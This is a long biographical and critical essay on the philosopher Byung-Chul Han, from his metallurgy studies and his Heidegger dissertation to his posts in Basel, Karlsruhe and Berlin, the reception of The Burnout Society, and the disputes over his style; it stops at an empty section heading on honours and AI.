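# Byung-Chul Han: from metallurgy in Seoul to philosophy in Berlin

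## How did a metallurgy student from Seoul come to write a thesis on Heidegger?

Byung-Chul Han is a philosopher and cultural critic who was born in South Korea in 1959 and writes in German. He studied metallurgy in Seoul, moved to Germany as a young man and earned a doctorate there with a thesis on Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher best known for *Being and Time* (1927). He has since published more than thirty books, most of them short. *The Burnout Society* (2010) made him one of the most widely read living philosophers.

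Nearly everything on record about Han's early life comes from Han himself, in a handful of interviews and a few stray lines in his books. He rarely talks about himself and keeps even his date of birth private. Cohen, in *The winter of civilisation*, suspects that this follows from his philosophy, since someone who attacks the pressure to reveal oneself would be wary of doing so. Because Han says so little, the same few anecdotes turn up repeatedly, sometimes with different details, and it matters a good deal who is telling them.

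The source closest to Han is a passage on leaving Korea from his book *Capitalism and the Death Drive*, which City Journal's *The Gadfly* reproduces. The next closest are interviews that print his answers. Armada published one, *Nos sentimos libres mientras nos explotamos a nosotros mismos*, in the Spanish newspaper ABC in February 2015. Ronald Düker interviewed him for *Philosophie Magazine*, and a blogger reposted that interview in machine translation as *Zizek +* (2023).

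These two interviews are probably not independent, so it is best to count them as one source. Han's answers about his youth agree almost word for word, down to a remark about names that he borrows from the philosopher Theodor W. Adorno. Armada mentions that Han shortened a list of more than forty questions and that part of the exchange took place by e-mail. Morán Roa (2024), in *Las cuestiones fundamentales de «El corazón de Heidegger» y su papel*, quotes a complaint about lifeless academic philosophy from a 2012 interview with Han, and the same complaint appears in Düker's text. Han therefore seems to have settled on this wording by 2012 and reused it three years later.

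### From Seoul to Freiburg

Han grew up Catholic. Carrasco Schlatter quotes his garden book, *In Praise of the Earth*, where he recalls a church beside the family home, his baptismal name, Alberto, and a daily rosary. His father was a civil engineer who worked on large public projects, and Cohen writes that the boy imitated him by tinkering with wires and chemicals in his bedroom. He stopped when he set off an explosion that almost blinded him and left scars he still has. He later studied metallurgy at Korea University in Seoul.

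The Argentine newspaper La Nación puts the explosion later. In La Nación's *Ya no necesitan doblegarte. Te convencieron para que te sometieras voluntariamente*, from April 2022, Han takes radios apart as a child, picks metallurgy at university, and then drops the degree after an experiment with chemicals at home nearly costs the family its house. If this is the same accident, one of the two accounts has the order wrong, and it is probably La Nación's. Han himself writes of leaving "after studying metallurgy in Korea", and he told El País in 2014 that he felt like an idiot at the end of the course, which is an odd way to describe a degree that an accident cut short. The chronology that accompanies Düker's interview also gives the course four years, 1978 to 1982, the usual length of a Korean bachelor's degree. (None of these accounts mentions an actual diploma, though.)

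Explaining why he left, Han writes that he used to look up at the sky over the campus and find it too beautiful to spend his whole life under it as a metallurgist. He also told El País that he could not change subject in Korea and that his family would not have allowed it. So he used metallurgy to leave the country. The technical university at Clausthal-Zellerfeld, an old mining town in the Harz mountains near Göttingen, admitted him to continue the subject, and he told his parents that he was going there to do so. He told Armada that he had to lie because they would not have let him go otherwise. He could not speak or read German. He does not describe attending a class at Clausthal in any of these accounts.

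Han was probably 22 when he moved to Germany. He gives that age in his own book and in his answers to Armada and Düker. *Byung-Chul Han* (2025), a blogger's copy of the Korean encyclopedia entry, traces the same age to an essay Han wrote for the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung in January 2017. La Nación gives 26, but in the journalist's narration, not in a quotation. The dates also favour 22. Han was born in 1959, so he was 22 for part of 1982, the year in which he finished metallurgy and began German studies, according to Düker's chronology. If he had arrived at 26, it would have been 1985 or later, at least three years after he began those studies.

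A harder conflict is between Han's own accounts. In *Capitalism and the Death Drive* he says he wanted to study philosophy, literature and theology, but he told El País that he had wanted to study German literature and knew nothing of philosophy. Moreno (2025), in *Guía de lectura de Byung-Chul Han*, reprints the Spanish wording, in which Han calls himself a romantic who meant to study literature but read too slowly for it and switched to philosophy. He explained that literature students have to read a great deal, whereas Hegel can be studied profitably at a page a day. (In La Nación the figure is five paragraphs.) The El País version is less flattering because of the slow reading, and it explains the change of subject, which the sentence in the book leaves out.

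The accounts also differ somewhat on where Han studied. He told El País that he first learned who Edmund Husserl and Heidegger were on arriving in Heidelberg, a city absent from every other account. Both philosophers taught at Freiburg, so he may have misspoken or been mistranscribed. According to Düker's chronology, Han studied philosophy, German and Catholic theology from 1982 to 1988, first in Freiburg and then in Munich, but La Nación says he started in Munich. Moreno adds that the French philosopher Jacques Derrida taught him, but neither the chronology nor Han's remarks to Armada and Düker support that.

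When Düker asked how a metallurgist becomes a philosopher, Han pointed to his name. He said that "Chul" sounds like the word for iron or metal but means light, and that *cheolhak*, the Korean word for philosophy, means the science of light, so perhaps he had only been following his name. Han was explaining his career in hindsight, but the characters of his given name, 炳哲, partly support his reading of it. The second character, 哲, ordinarily means "wise", but Korean dictionaries traditionally gloss it as "bright", so "light" is a fair reading. It is also the first character of 哲學, philosophy. The link to metal is a pun, because iron is a different character, 鐵, that is pronounced the same way in Korean.

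Han has not disowned his training in metallurgy. Cohen reports that Han told Die Zeit he now tinkers with thought instead of wires and soldering irons. In a talk covered by IHU (2022), a Brazilian Jesuit institute, he argued that a technician cannot hate technology.

### Heidegger on mood

Han received his doctorate from Freiburg in 1994. His dissertation, on the concept of *Stimmung* in Heidegger, was published by Fink in Munich in 1996 as *Heideggers Herz* ("Heidegger's Heart"). The Bavarian State Library's record lists the 183-page book as a Freiburg dissertation.

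*Stimmung* is the everyday German word for mood and for the tuning of an instrument. Heidegger uses it for the attunement through which the world matters to us before we reason about it. In *Byung-Chul Han lector de Heidegger*, Butierrez (2025) defines moods in this sense as basic structures of existence that condition how we relate to the world, which sets them apart from passing feelings.

Someone alone in a kitchen at night hears a step in the hall. The door suddenly seems too far away, the window latch matters, and the newspaper on the table goes unnoticed. On a dull Sunday afternoon in the same kitchen, the door, latch and newspaper all seem equally unimportant to the same person, while the clock is hard to ignore. Heidegger thinks the frightened person meets the door as an escape route from the start, and can be afraid of a noise only because things already matter to them. This reverses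 the common-sense view that people first perceive a neutral room and then add feelings to it.

Heidegger can accept that the door is three metres away in either case without accepting that fear merely redirects attention. He argues that measuring requires a mood too, a calm in which things stand still to be looked at, and that this calm has no special claim to come first. People move from one mood to another but are never without one. They find themselves in a mood without choosing it, much as they find themselves born in a particular place and time.

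Heidegger gives a special role to moods that, unlike fear, have no particular object. In anxiety, no particular thing threatens us, and familiar things lose their significance all at once. In the lecture *What Is Metaphysics?* (1929), he says that anxiety brings us before "the nothing". Morán Roa explains that this encounter makes us free to let things be what they are and lets us be astonished that there is anything at all. Deep boredom instead settles over everything like a silent fog. Because nothing in particular appeals any more, a person confronts the bare fact of having a life to lead.

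### What Han added

Han accepts most of this and asks who is listening. *El corazón de Heidegger* (Han, 2021), the Spanish edition of the book, opens with Kant, who blamed his hypochondria on a narrow chest that left his heart little room to move. Han sees this Kant as the modern subject, shut in and hearing only itself. The cure is what Han, borrowing from Deuteronomy, calls a "circumcision of the heart", a cut that opens the heart to what is other than itself. The heart then serves as the organ of mood, tuned from outside.

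Han applies this standard to Heidegger. He argues that the early Heidegger met it only in part, because he still made the self the centre from which the world opens up, and that the later Heidegger went further. Morán Roa finds Han sceptical about boredom for the same reason, since Heidegger thinks boredom brings freedom only when a person resolves upon their own existence, which leads back to the self.

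A defender of *Being and Time* can reply with Butierrez's point that Heidegger makes being with others part of human existence from the outset, so the self was never closed off from them. Han's objection still holds in a narrower form, because someone who exists with others in this sense may still listen to nobody, and the early Heidegger does prize the moods that isolate.

Han criticises both Heidegger and Derrida, one of Heidegger's critics. Derrida wanted a heart that scatters among many voices, and Han replies that a heart with no rhythm would stop. Against Heidegger, he argues that an art of living built on one gathered voice reaches its limit once the world fills with other people's hearts and they conflict. Han gives pain the longest chapter, about ninety pages in the Spanish edition, because pain breaks thinking open to what it cannot control. Two more chapters are about goose bumps,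 and one treats them as a trace of the divine, which clearly reflects his study of theology.

Much of the book's argument rests on the metaphor of the heart, and readers who want each step spelled out will struggle. Moosburger (2024), in *HAN, Byung-Chul. O coração de Heidegger*, warns newcomers that Han's language overlaps with Heidegger's. A Chinese article, *沉思与寂静* ("Contemplation and Silence"), places the book partly outside orthodox Heidegger scholarship and traces its ideas through much of Han's later work. One of those ideas is reserve, a refusal to treat everything as calculable. Decades later, Han used mood to argue that machines do not think.

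### The German academic ladder

In the German-speaking countries, a doctorate is only the first step toward a professorship. The candidate writes a dissertation, defends it and normally has to publish it, which probably explains the Fink edition. The next step is the habilitation, a second thesis and examination that qualify a scholar for a professorship. A scholar with a habilitation may teach as a *Privatdozent*, without a chair and often for little or no pay. To become a professor, a Privatdozent must be offered a vacant chair, usually at a different university, and many never are.

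According to Düker's chronology, Han defended his second, higher thesis at Basel in 2000, worked there as a Privatdozent for the next ten years, and gained a chair in Karlsruhe in 2010, when he was about 50. That chronology puts the defence in Switzerland, although the same magazine's introduction calls him the only foreign-born student to have defended a higher thesis in philosophy in Germany.

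## What posts did he hold in Basel, Karlsruhe and Berlin, and what did he write before he was famous?

The chronology is right about the habilitation, and the magazine's introduction has the wrong country. Han took his habilitation at the University of Basel in 2000, according to *Diversität im Dialog* (2012), the course catalogue for his first term at the Berlin University of the Arts (UdK). The CTM Festival, a Berlin music festival that hosted him in 2012, gives the same place and year.

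It is less clear what he submitted. According to one unconfirmed report, the thesis was about Derrida, but neither UdK nor the festival mentions a subject. He may have submitted several publications instead of a single thesis, since the University of Basel currently accepts "other equivalent publications" and may have done so in 2000. If Han did write a thesis, *Tod und Alterität* ("Death and Alterity") is a plausible candidate, though this is only a guess based on the book's publication in 2002 and the two years his dissertation had taken to reach print.

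### Ten years without a chair

Under Basel's current rules, a candidate also has to show teaching ability and give a trial lecture followed by a discussion. A Privatdozent must then teach a course of two hours a week, and the faculty checks every five years that the teaching continues. The details may have been different in Han's day, but the workload was probably similar. He held the post for a decade and published eight books in that time.

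Published biographies disagree about Han's posts between 2000 and 2012. According to RelBib's *Han, Byung-Chul 1959-*, a library record for researchers in religious studies, he was a Privatdozent at Basel from 2000 to 2010, then a professor in Karlsruhe until September 2012 and in Berlin from October 2012. The Princess of Asturias Foundation's *Byung-Chul Han, Princess of Asturias Award for Communication and Humanities* (2025) states that he taught at Basel until 2012. The author page *Byung-Chul Han* in the database of Traduki, a European translation network, omits Basel and lists him as a professor in Karlsruhe from 2000 to 2012.

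RelBib's dates are the best of the three. The record draws partly on an online encyclopedia, so it would be weak evidence on its own, but notes written at the time support it. *Byung-Chul Han*, a note from the Berlin media-art festival transmediale, describes him as a lecturer at Basel since 2000 and mentions a book from 2005 as recent, which rules out Traduki's version. The CTM Festival dates the Karlsruhe appointment to summer 2010. Traduki and the foundation each seem to have extended one post to cover the whole period between the habilitation and the move to Berlin. The foundation could still be right if Han kept up some teaching at Basel after 2010, but its dates are not very reliable. For example, it dates *Gute Unterhaltung* ("Good Entertainment") to 2017, eleven years after the first edition.

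### Karlsruhe and Berlin

Han became Professor of Philosophy and Media Theory at the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design (HfG Karlsruhe), which already had well-known philosophers. According to the entry *Staatliche Hochschule für Gestaltung Karlsruhe, HfG* in basis wien, an Austrian archive of contemporary art, Peter Sloterdijk had taught philosophy and aesthetics there since 1992, and the art theorist Boris Groys had taught philosophy and media theory since 1994. Sloterdijk, known for *Critique of Cynical Reason* (1983), was one of the most famous philosophers in Germany.

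Han was appointed in the same year *The Burnout Society* came out. German universities often take a year or more to fill a chair, so the school presumably chose him for his earlier books rather than the one that made him famous.

Han stayed in Karlsruhe for about two years. An author note from Berlin's international literature festival, *Byung-Chul Han*, still lists him there when *The Transparency Society* (2012) was his latest book. His next book appeared in September 2012, and he gave his first lecture at UdK on 22 October.

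UdK, which trains artists, designers, musicians and actors, hired Han as professor of cultural studies to run a new general studies programme, the Studium Generale. The programme began as a pilot that winter, and a year later UdK extended it to all new undergraduates. It is not a degree subject, according to UdK Berlin's *What is Studium Generale?*. Students on most courses take ten credit points of it alongside their main training. By 2015 they also had to attend an introductory lecture in cultural studies during their first year, and Han gave one of these lectures.

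A later transmediale note, also titled *Byung-Chul Han*, describes him as directing the programme, but this is fully accurate only for the pilot year. The winter catalogue, UdK Berlin's *Diversität im Dialog* (2013), lists his colleague Thomas Düllo as the incoming managing director and Han as head of a strand on current debates. UdK Berlin's *Diversität im Dialog* (2015) still lists Düllo as managing director, although both catalogues also describe Han as the professor responsible for the Studium Generale. They probably divided the work, with Düllo handling the administration.

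Han often lectured on a subject before publishing a book on it. His first lecture course, in 2012, was called "The Other", and *The Expulsion of the Other* followed in 2016. In spring 2013, according to UdK Berlin's *Diversität im Dialog* (2013), he lectured on digital media and argued that they reprogram people's behaviour before anyone consciously decides on it. *In the Swarm*, on the same subject, came out that year. He taught a course on ritual in 2015 and published *The Disappearance of Rituals* in 2019. He also taught a seminar in which students watched a Hitchcock film at each meeting and analysed it philosophically.

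The end of Han's Berlin post is usually dated to 2017, but it is poorly documented. He appears regularly in UdK Berlin's *Archiv der Sonderveranstaltungen*, a list of special events, up to June 2016, including a conversation with the artist Ai Weiwei that January. His absence after that means little, because most of the later entries name nobody. A contributor note in The Believer still calls him a professor at UdK. It probably dates from 2018, since it refers to three books published in an MIT Press series in 2017 as "previous", but publicity notes are often out of date. The Austrian GLOBART Academy's page *Byung-Chul Han* describes him as a former professor who still gives occasional courses at UdK.

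All of this fits Han leaving in or around 2017 and teaching occasionally afterwards, but none of it proves the year. If 2017 is correct, he left at about 58, well before the normal retirement age.

### Eleven books before 2010

UdK's 2012 catalogue lists the books with their cities and years. The table adds the publishers.

| Year | German title | In English | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | *Heideggers Herz* | Heidegger's Heart | Fink |
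| 1998 | *Todesarten* | Kinds of Death | Fink |
| 1999 | *Martin Heidegger. Eine Einführung* | Martin Heidegger: An Introduction | Fink |
| 2002 | *Philosophie des Zen-Buddhismus* | The Philosophy of Zen Buddhism | Reclam |
| 2002 | *Tod und Alterität* | Death and Alterity | Fink |
| 2005 | *Hyperkulturalität* | Hyperculture | Merve |
| 2005 | *Was ist Macht?* | What Is Power? | Reclam |
| 2005 | *Hegel und die Macht* | Hegel and Power | Fink |
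| 2006 | *Gute Unterhaltung* | Good Entertainment | Vorwerk 8 |
| 2007 | *Abwesen* | Absence | Merve |
| 2009 | *Duft der Zeit* | The Scent of Time | transcript |

Fink and transcript are academic presses, and Merve is a small Berlin publisher of theory paperbacks. Reclam, by contrast, publishes the cheap yellow booklets that most German pupils use. So Han was writing short, affordable introductions well before 2010, though most of his work was still for specialists.

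Cohen finds these books much more varied than the later ones. They share a concern Han had already brought to Heidegger, which is whether a self can be open to anything besides itself. In the two books on death he asks how people's attitudes to their own death affect the way they treat others. *Hegel und die Macht* is subtitled "an essay on friendliness", by which Han means meeting others without trying to absorb them.

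He found a model for this in East Asia. *Philosophie des Zen-Buddhismus* compares Zen with Western philosophers from Plato to Heidegger and ends with a chapter on friendliness. The title of *Abwesen* plays on *Wesen*, the German word for essence. Han contrasts a Western habit of looking for fixed essences in things with an East Asian feeling for absence and emptiness. Both generalizations are very broad, and a historian of either tradition would want to add many exceptions.

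The remaining books are closer to the cultural criticism that made him famous. *Hyperkulturalität* is about a global culture in which networking goes together with what transmediale's note calls "deracination", the loss of roots in a place. In *Gute Unterhaltung* Han questions the Western assumption that serious art has to involve suffering. In *Duft der Zeit* he argues that when life loses its narrative, time breaks up into separate moments that lead nowhere, and people lose the ability to linger over anything.

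### The argument of *What Is Power?*

Han thinks that forcing someone to do something is a weak kind of power, which people mistake for the standard kind. The sociologist Max Weber's definition of power, the chance of getting one's way in a social relationship even against resistance, naturally brings this kind to mind. In Cohen's account of the book, people treat power and coercion as inseparable because they often see them together, but power relies on threats and violence only when it is "poor in mediation".

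Mediation, a term from Hegel, here means whatever comes between the will of the powerful and the actions of the people who obey, and lets those people take that will as their own. Laws, customs and shared purposes can all do this. When there is little mediation, an order feels alien and people obey it reluctantly, but when there is a lot, the order seems to serve their own needs and they obey it willingly.

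Suppose a landlord wants each of his tenants to do a day's unpaid harvest work every October. He sends a bailiff to threaten them with eviction, and they turn up, work slowly and leave when the bailiff does. His son writes the day into the leases and holds a feast after the work, and most of the tenants come without complaint. By the grandson's time, the harvest day is a custom. Nobody remembers being told to come, anyone who stayed at home would feel ashamed, and the work gets done even when the grandson is abroad.

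The grandson has no bailiff, but in Han's view he is the most powerful of the three. He gets better work for less effort, and his tenants are unlikely to rebel because they see nothing to rebel against. A threat reminds people that they could refuse. Han concludes that an absolute power would never show itself and would blend "completely into what goes without saying".

But we can imagine a second village with no landlord, where the farmers take turns bringing in each other's harvest. They work just as willingly, take the custom just as much for granted, and nobody threatens them. If power needs neither resistance nor sanctions, Han has to explain why the first village is a case of power and the second a case of agreement.

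His best answer draws on the theologian Paul Tillich's idea that power is centred on a self that wills itself. The tenants carry on the grandson's will without him carrying on theirs, whereas the farmers carry on one another's. The distinction depends on whose purposes the work serves, however willing the workers are.

I think this separates the two villages, but it also counts many harmless things as power. For example, an orchestra carries out its conductor's idea of a symphony, often gladly. Han can accept that this is power, since he does not think power is bad in itself, but then he needs another way to explain what is wrong with the harvest day.

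One option is to ask what would happen if a tenant refused. If the bailiff came back, the grandson had been relying on the threat of coercion all along. If nothing happened, he seems to have little hold over his tenants beyond a habit they could drop. Another option comes from the political theorist Steven Lukes, who argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that power can shape people's wishes against their real interests. To use that argument, Han would have to say what the tenants' real interests are, apart from what they want.

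The more modest part of Han's argument still holds despite these objections. Power that depends less on threats usually takes less effort to maintain and lasts longer. Weber would have agreed, as he wrote at length about rule that people obey because they believe it is legitimate. The idea of an absolute, invisible power is much weaker. If the strongest power leaves no trace, then finding no sign of it isn't evidence against it, and a critic can claim to see it wherever people get along.

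Cohen thinks the book anticipates *The Burnout Society*, in which people willingly exploit themselves for the benefit of capital. Tillich's answer is harder to apply there, because capital is not a person and has no will.

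## How did a 72-page essay make him known around the world?

In *The Burnout Society*, people give themselves orders, so Han's argument no longer needs a ruler whose will others carry out. The small Berlin publisher Matthes & Seitz published the essay in October 2010 as *Müdigkeitsgesellschaft*, literally "tiredness society". The German title is broader than the English one. Most of the essay is about exhaustion from overwork, but Han ends by praising another kind of tiredness, in which people stop striving and become open to one another. He takes this idea from the Austrian writer Peter Handke.

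### From "you must" to "you can"

The French philosopher Michel Foucault described a "disciplinary society", in which prisons, barracks and factories train people to obey. In *The Burnout Society*, Han (2015) argues that fitness studios, office towers and airports have replaced these institutions in what he calls an achievement society. There, projects, initiatives and motivation replace prohibitions and commands, and "can" replaces "may not" and "should".

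Han attributes the change to the pursuit of productivity. Discipline raises output only up to a point, because people who work under orders tend to do what is required and then stop. People who want to find out how much they can do have no such stopping point. Han thinks that discipline persists in ambitious workers, who have already learned habits such as turning up on time. He writes that "the Can does not revoke the Should".

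He then turns to exploitation. Factory workers on long hours and low pay can see who profits from them, but in an achievement society people drive themselves, so that "the exploiter is simultaneously the exploited". Han thinks they work harder this way than a boss could make them, because it feels like freedom. He told Armada that this is why burnout starts with euphoria. He also thinks self-exploitation prevents revolt, since people who see themselves as one-person businesses blame themselves when they fail.

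Cohen recognised his own early career in this. Research was the only part of his academic job that clearly counted as achievement, but teaching, marking and committees took up most of his time. He remembers returning to an article in the few hours left, realising he had to read a dozen more sources before he could write, noticing how tired he was, and being unable either to work or to stop.

Nobody had ordered him to write that evening. Cohen explains the difference with two terms from Freud. The superego is an inner overseer whose commands seem to come from someone else, while the ego-ideal is an image of one's better self that keeps offering encouragement. No article is ever good enough for the ego-ideal, but a tired academic can resent an overseer much more easily.

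A trade unionist would call those evenings unpaid overtime. Universities hire and promote people for their publications, so the employer was partly responsible. Looking at academics who have secured permanent posts could help tell the two explanations apart. If they stop working in the evenings, fear for their jobs was probably the reason, but if they carry on, Han's explanation looks better. There are surely academics of both kinds, but Han writes as if they were all the second.

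His account also fits some jobs much better than others. *Why Is Digital Freedom Making Us Exhausted and Sad?* (Elmore, 2026) applies it to people who work on screens with no visible overseer. That limit is sensible, because a warehouse worker whose scanner times every item is effectively being supervised.

### Exhaustion instead of infection

*Müdigkeitsgesellschaft* opens with the claim that every age has its characteristic illnesses. Han argues that antibiotics ended the age of bacteria, immunology ended the age of viruses, and the early 21st century is an age of depression, attention deficit disorder, borderline personality disorder and burnout. He calls these conditions infarctions, not infections. An infarction, such as a heart attack, is the death of tissue that has lost its blood supply, which can happen without an invader.

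In Han's account, an immune system attacks whatever is foreign to the body, even when it is harmless. He thinks the Cold War followed the same pattern, with its walls and its clear division between friend and enemy. Too much work or information is a different kind of threat, because it is only more of what people already have and want. Han calls this an excess of "positivity", and by "negativity" he means resistance or refusal. The French theorist Jean Baudrillard had noticed the excess before him but described it as a virus. Han objects that more of the same cannot provoke an immune response, so the comparison must be wrong.

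Han's contrast works as an image of social change, but medicine does not support it. In autoimmune diseases the body attacks its own tissue, and excess body fat, one of his examples, attracts immune cells and causes inflammation. A pandemic began ten years after he declared the viral age over. He also wrote that people saw immigrants as a burden more than a threat, a claim that has been hard to defend since the European elections of the later 2010s.

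His argument is stronger against the French sociologist Alain Ehrenberg, who thinks people become depressed because they are tired of having to become themselves. Han blames the pressure to achieve and the weakening of ties between people. The two explanations suggest different remedies, since someone worn out by targets needs fewer targets rather than a clearer identity. But Han offers no evidence that favors his explanation over Ehrenberg's.

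### The transparency society

*The Transparency Society* (Han, 2012) applies the same reasoning to disclosure. People in such a society feel constant pressure to show themselves, though nobody has to force them, and they come to treat secrecy and distance as faults. Han told Armada that the police state in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* relied on torture chambers, whereas people today post, share and press "like" of their own accord, which makes them easy to watch.

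Han believes that this openness makes people more alike. A secret or an unfamiliar view slows a conversation because the listener has to stop and interpret it, while agreement passes quickly. Where speed matters most, people learn to leave out whatever is strange about them.

Armada objected that transparency also stops powerful people from lying. Han replied that anyone who connects it only with corruption and freedom of information is ignoring its scope, which does not answer the objection. A law that opens a ministry's accounts and an app that coaxes teenagers into posting photographs both increase disclosure, but the people exposed by the law have far more power than the teenagers. Han's criticism is convincing about the app. He extends it to the ministry by arguing that trust only makes sense where we do not know everything, so a demand for total openness is a sign that trust has already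 gone. He may be right, but voters often have good reasons for losing trust.

### How the books travelled

Publishers in Korea and Spain quickly took up *Müdigkeitsgesellschaft*. An English translation did not appear until August 2015, when Stanford University Press published *The Burnout Society* and announced it as the first of Han's works in English.

| Language | Title | Publisher | Year | Translator |
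|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | *P'iro sahoe* | Moonji | 2012 | Kim Tae-hwan |
| Spanish | *La sociedad del cansancio* | Herder | 2012 | Arantzazu Saratxaga Arregi |
| English | *The Burnout Society* | Stanford | 2015 | Erik Butler |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | *Sociedade do cansaço* | Vozes | 2015 | Enio Paulo Giachini |

Open Library's list of editions, *Müdigkeitsgesellschaft* (2010), confirms the date of the Korean edition, and a library record for *The burnout society* (2015) lists Butler. Yaccar (2023) gives the publisher and year of the Brazilian edition.

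Large German trade publishers soon took on Han too. S. Fischer published *Psychopolitik* in 2014 and *The Expulsion of the Other* in 2016, and Ullstein published his garden book in 2018. But he never left Matthes & Seitz, which issued a 115-page edition of *Müdigkeitsgesellschaft* in 2016 with two added essays.

Butler also translated *The Transparency Society* into English for Stanford, *In the Swarm* and *The Agony of Eros* for MIT Press, and *Psychopolitics* for Verso. Polity has published most of the books since then. *Red Dragonflies*, in The Lamp, lists four Polity translations by Daniel Steuer, among them *The Scent of Time* and *Non-things*, and Wieland Hoban's translation of *The Expulsion of the Other*. Polity later published Han's early books too, including *What Is Power?*, so English readers knew him as a critic of overwork before they knew him as a scholar of Hegel and Zen.

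Most sales claims come from the publishers. Matthes & Seitz advertises *The Burnout Society* (2010) as translated into "over 35 languages". Its list of foreign sales has 34 markets, some of which share a language, so the total may include regional languages such as Catalan or contracts missing from the list. The same page gives "Print run: 14", which presumably means that the essay is in its fourteenth printing. For *The Transparency Society*, the publisher lists print run 6 and 20 foreign markets. Moreno, in the guide for Herder, puts Han's total sales in the millions but gives no breakdown. That is plausible for so many books in so many languages, but nobody outside the trade seems to have counted the sales.

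### Why Spanish readers took to him

Magis' *El monje del enjambre* (2026), a profile in a Mexican university magazine, calls Han the most widely read philosopher of the past fifteen years in the Spanish-speaking world. It cites no sales figures, but the number of interviews, guides and attacks in Spanish makes the claim believable.

Part of the explanation is that the books arrived early. According to Armada, Herder had published five of them by February 2015, when English readers still had none. Bigger firms later published Han too. *From Democracy to Infocracy*, an article in a Chilean journal, lists *No-cosas* (2021), *Infocracia* (2022) and *Vida contemplativa* (2023) under Taurus, and Paidós published his book on God.

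The timing also suited Spain, where about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed in 2012 and 2013. An essay about people who blame themselves for failing had an obvious audience in a country with so many unemployed graduates. Han told Armada that he understood Spaniards well because South Korea had been through the same thing after the Asian financial crisis. The International Monetary Fund had brought money and "stolen our soul", he said, and Koreans who failed now felt ashamed instead of angry. The comparison is loose, since the money for Spain's bank rescue came from the eurozone's rescue fund, not the IMF.

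Han's success in Latin America, where most Spanish speakers live, probably owes more to the shared language than to the Spanish crisis, because one translation can serve about twenty countries. Local scholars have also taken up his work. Almeyda published a book on Han's thought with a Colombian university press, and a year later made the case for him to Colombian readers in *¿Por qué leer a Byung-Chul Han en Colombia?* (2024). In the United States, by contrast, Elmore finds that Han's audience has grown mostly outside universities.

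### A film, and books on religion and music

Han did little to promote himself. When Armada came to interview him in Berlin, he refused to be photographed because the light was poor and there were already too many pictures of him online. Yet he appears in a 2015 documentary by Isabella Gresser, whose title pairs *Müdigkeitsgesellschaft* with Seoul and Berlin. Magis reproduces a still that shows him as a student in Freiburg.

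His latest books are more personal too. *Speaking About God* came out in Spanish in 2025, translated by Lara Cortés, and in English in 2026. In it Han draws on Simone Weil, the French philosopher and mystic, who thought that attention at its purest is prayer. La Nación's review, *Byung-Chul Han*, quotes his main claim, that the crisis of religion is also "a crisis of attention". He argues that people have lost the patience to look and listen, as well as their faith in God and in the Church. But churches in western Europe were emptying decades before the smartphone, so digital distraction can explain only the later part of the decline.

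Han has written about hope in a similar spirit. In *L'idiot et le bleu du ciel*, Pinaud (2026) reviews Olivier Mannoni's French translation of *The Spirit of Hope*, in which Han describes a hope that does not depend on how things turn out. Pinaud finds him a little starry-eyed and calls him a kind of new German Romantic.

*The Tonality of Thought* (Polity, 2026) collects three lectures that Han gave in German over two weeks in 2023. In *'The Tonality of Thought' by Byung-Chul Han, Reviewed*, Rappolt considers it Han's most intimate book. Han recalls hearing Bach's Chaconne at 17 or 18 and immediately buying a cheap violin, which he never managed to learn. He now plays the aria from the *Goldberg Variations* on most mornings. Elmore reports that he walks between his piano and his desk about twenty times a day and goes back to Bach whenever he has no words.

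The book's title recalls *Stimmung*, the subject of Han's dissertation. He also repeats a phrase of Heidegger's when he says that for him "thinking is thanking".

### The dispute over his style

In *El infierno de Byung-Chul Han*, published in the Spanish philosophy journal SCIO, Zamora Bonilla (2022) complains that Han hardly argues at all. He proposes, as an experiment, cutting Han's last ten or fifteen books into chapters and making new books from a dozen chapters picked at random. He predicts that few newcomers to Han would notice anything wrong.

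This is more serious than a joke about repetition, because the later steps of an argument depend on the earlier ones. If Han's chapters can go in any order, none of them supports another, and a reader who doubts one sentence can check it only against more sentences like it.

Cohen's criticism is more convincing because he admires Han. He objects to absolute statements such as "The unconscious plays no part in depression". Han also dismisses all of the American artist Jeff Koons's work without examining any one piece closely. Han's main complaint is that people no longer pay attention to what is particular, yet he fails to do so here himself. Cohen wishes he would write about a single artwork, place or person.

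Han defended short books to Armada with some bravado. He said authors write thick books because they cannot think of the few sentences that would bring the world down, so it is progress that his own keep getting shorter. Yaccar reports that he writes three sentences a day, or about 1,100 a year. *Müdigkeitsgesellschaft* has roughly ten sentences to a page, so a year's writing would fill about a hundred pages, enough for one short book and part of another.

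A short text can still be rigorous, and Zamora Bonilla's charge goes too far. Han's case against Baudrillard has premises and a conclusion, and it would not make sense in a different order. Bellver Capella and Romero-Wenz (2022), in *Byung-Chul Han*, a reply of sorts in the same journal five months later, accept that he often dismisses major thinkers with little argument, but they deny that his ideas lack logical connection. They compare him to Socrates, who saw himself as a gadfly stinging a sleepy horse. Han made the same comparison in his 2025 speech in Oviedo, which La Nación's *Byung-Chul Han, al recibir el Premio Princesa de Asturias* (2025) reports. He said his writings had irritated people but had also woken many of them up.

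Han told ArtReview that he practises philosophy as art (*Byung-Chul Han*), but that doesn't excuse errors in his many factual claims. For example, he told Armada that South Korea has the highest suicide rate in the world, when it has the highest among rich countries.

Zamora Bonilla cites suicide rates as evidence against Han's central claim. Between the early 1990s and 2017, he reports, the world rate fell from 16 to 10 per 100,000 people a year, and China's fell from 21 to 7. South Korea's roughly doubled from 11, which may have influenced how Han sees other countries. Zamora Bonilla adds that a rise in diagnoses proves little, just as the number of fillings today does not prove that teeth were better in 1800.

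His point about diagnoses is the stronger of the two. Suicide is a poor measure of exhaustion, and much of the fall in China's suicide rate probably came from people leaving the countryside, where lethal pesticides were easy to get. In the United States, which resembles Han's achievement society far more closely, the rate rose from about 10 to 14 between 2000 and 2017. So the figures do not refute Han, but he announced an epidemic without giving any figures.

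The quarrel resumed after Han's award. In December 2025 Iván Darío Ávila Gaitán published an article in the Colombian edition of Le Monde diplomatique whose title means "A prize for philosophy without philosophising". Almeyda answered him in the same paper in October 2026, in *Byung-Chul Han no tiene la culpa (de que lo queramos tanto)* ("Byung-Chul Han is not to blame for our loving him so much"). He argues that Han's books, besides describing the present, amount to a project of resistance to the forms of power Han analyses. He also objects to critics who call Han a "populariser" to deny him the status of a true philosopher.

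Almeyda is right that a large readership does not disqualify a philosopher. But a project of resistance can be badly argued, and people who want to resist something especially need to know whether the diagnosis is correct.

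## What has he been honoured for, and what has he said about artificial intelligence?

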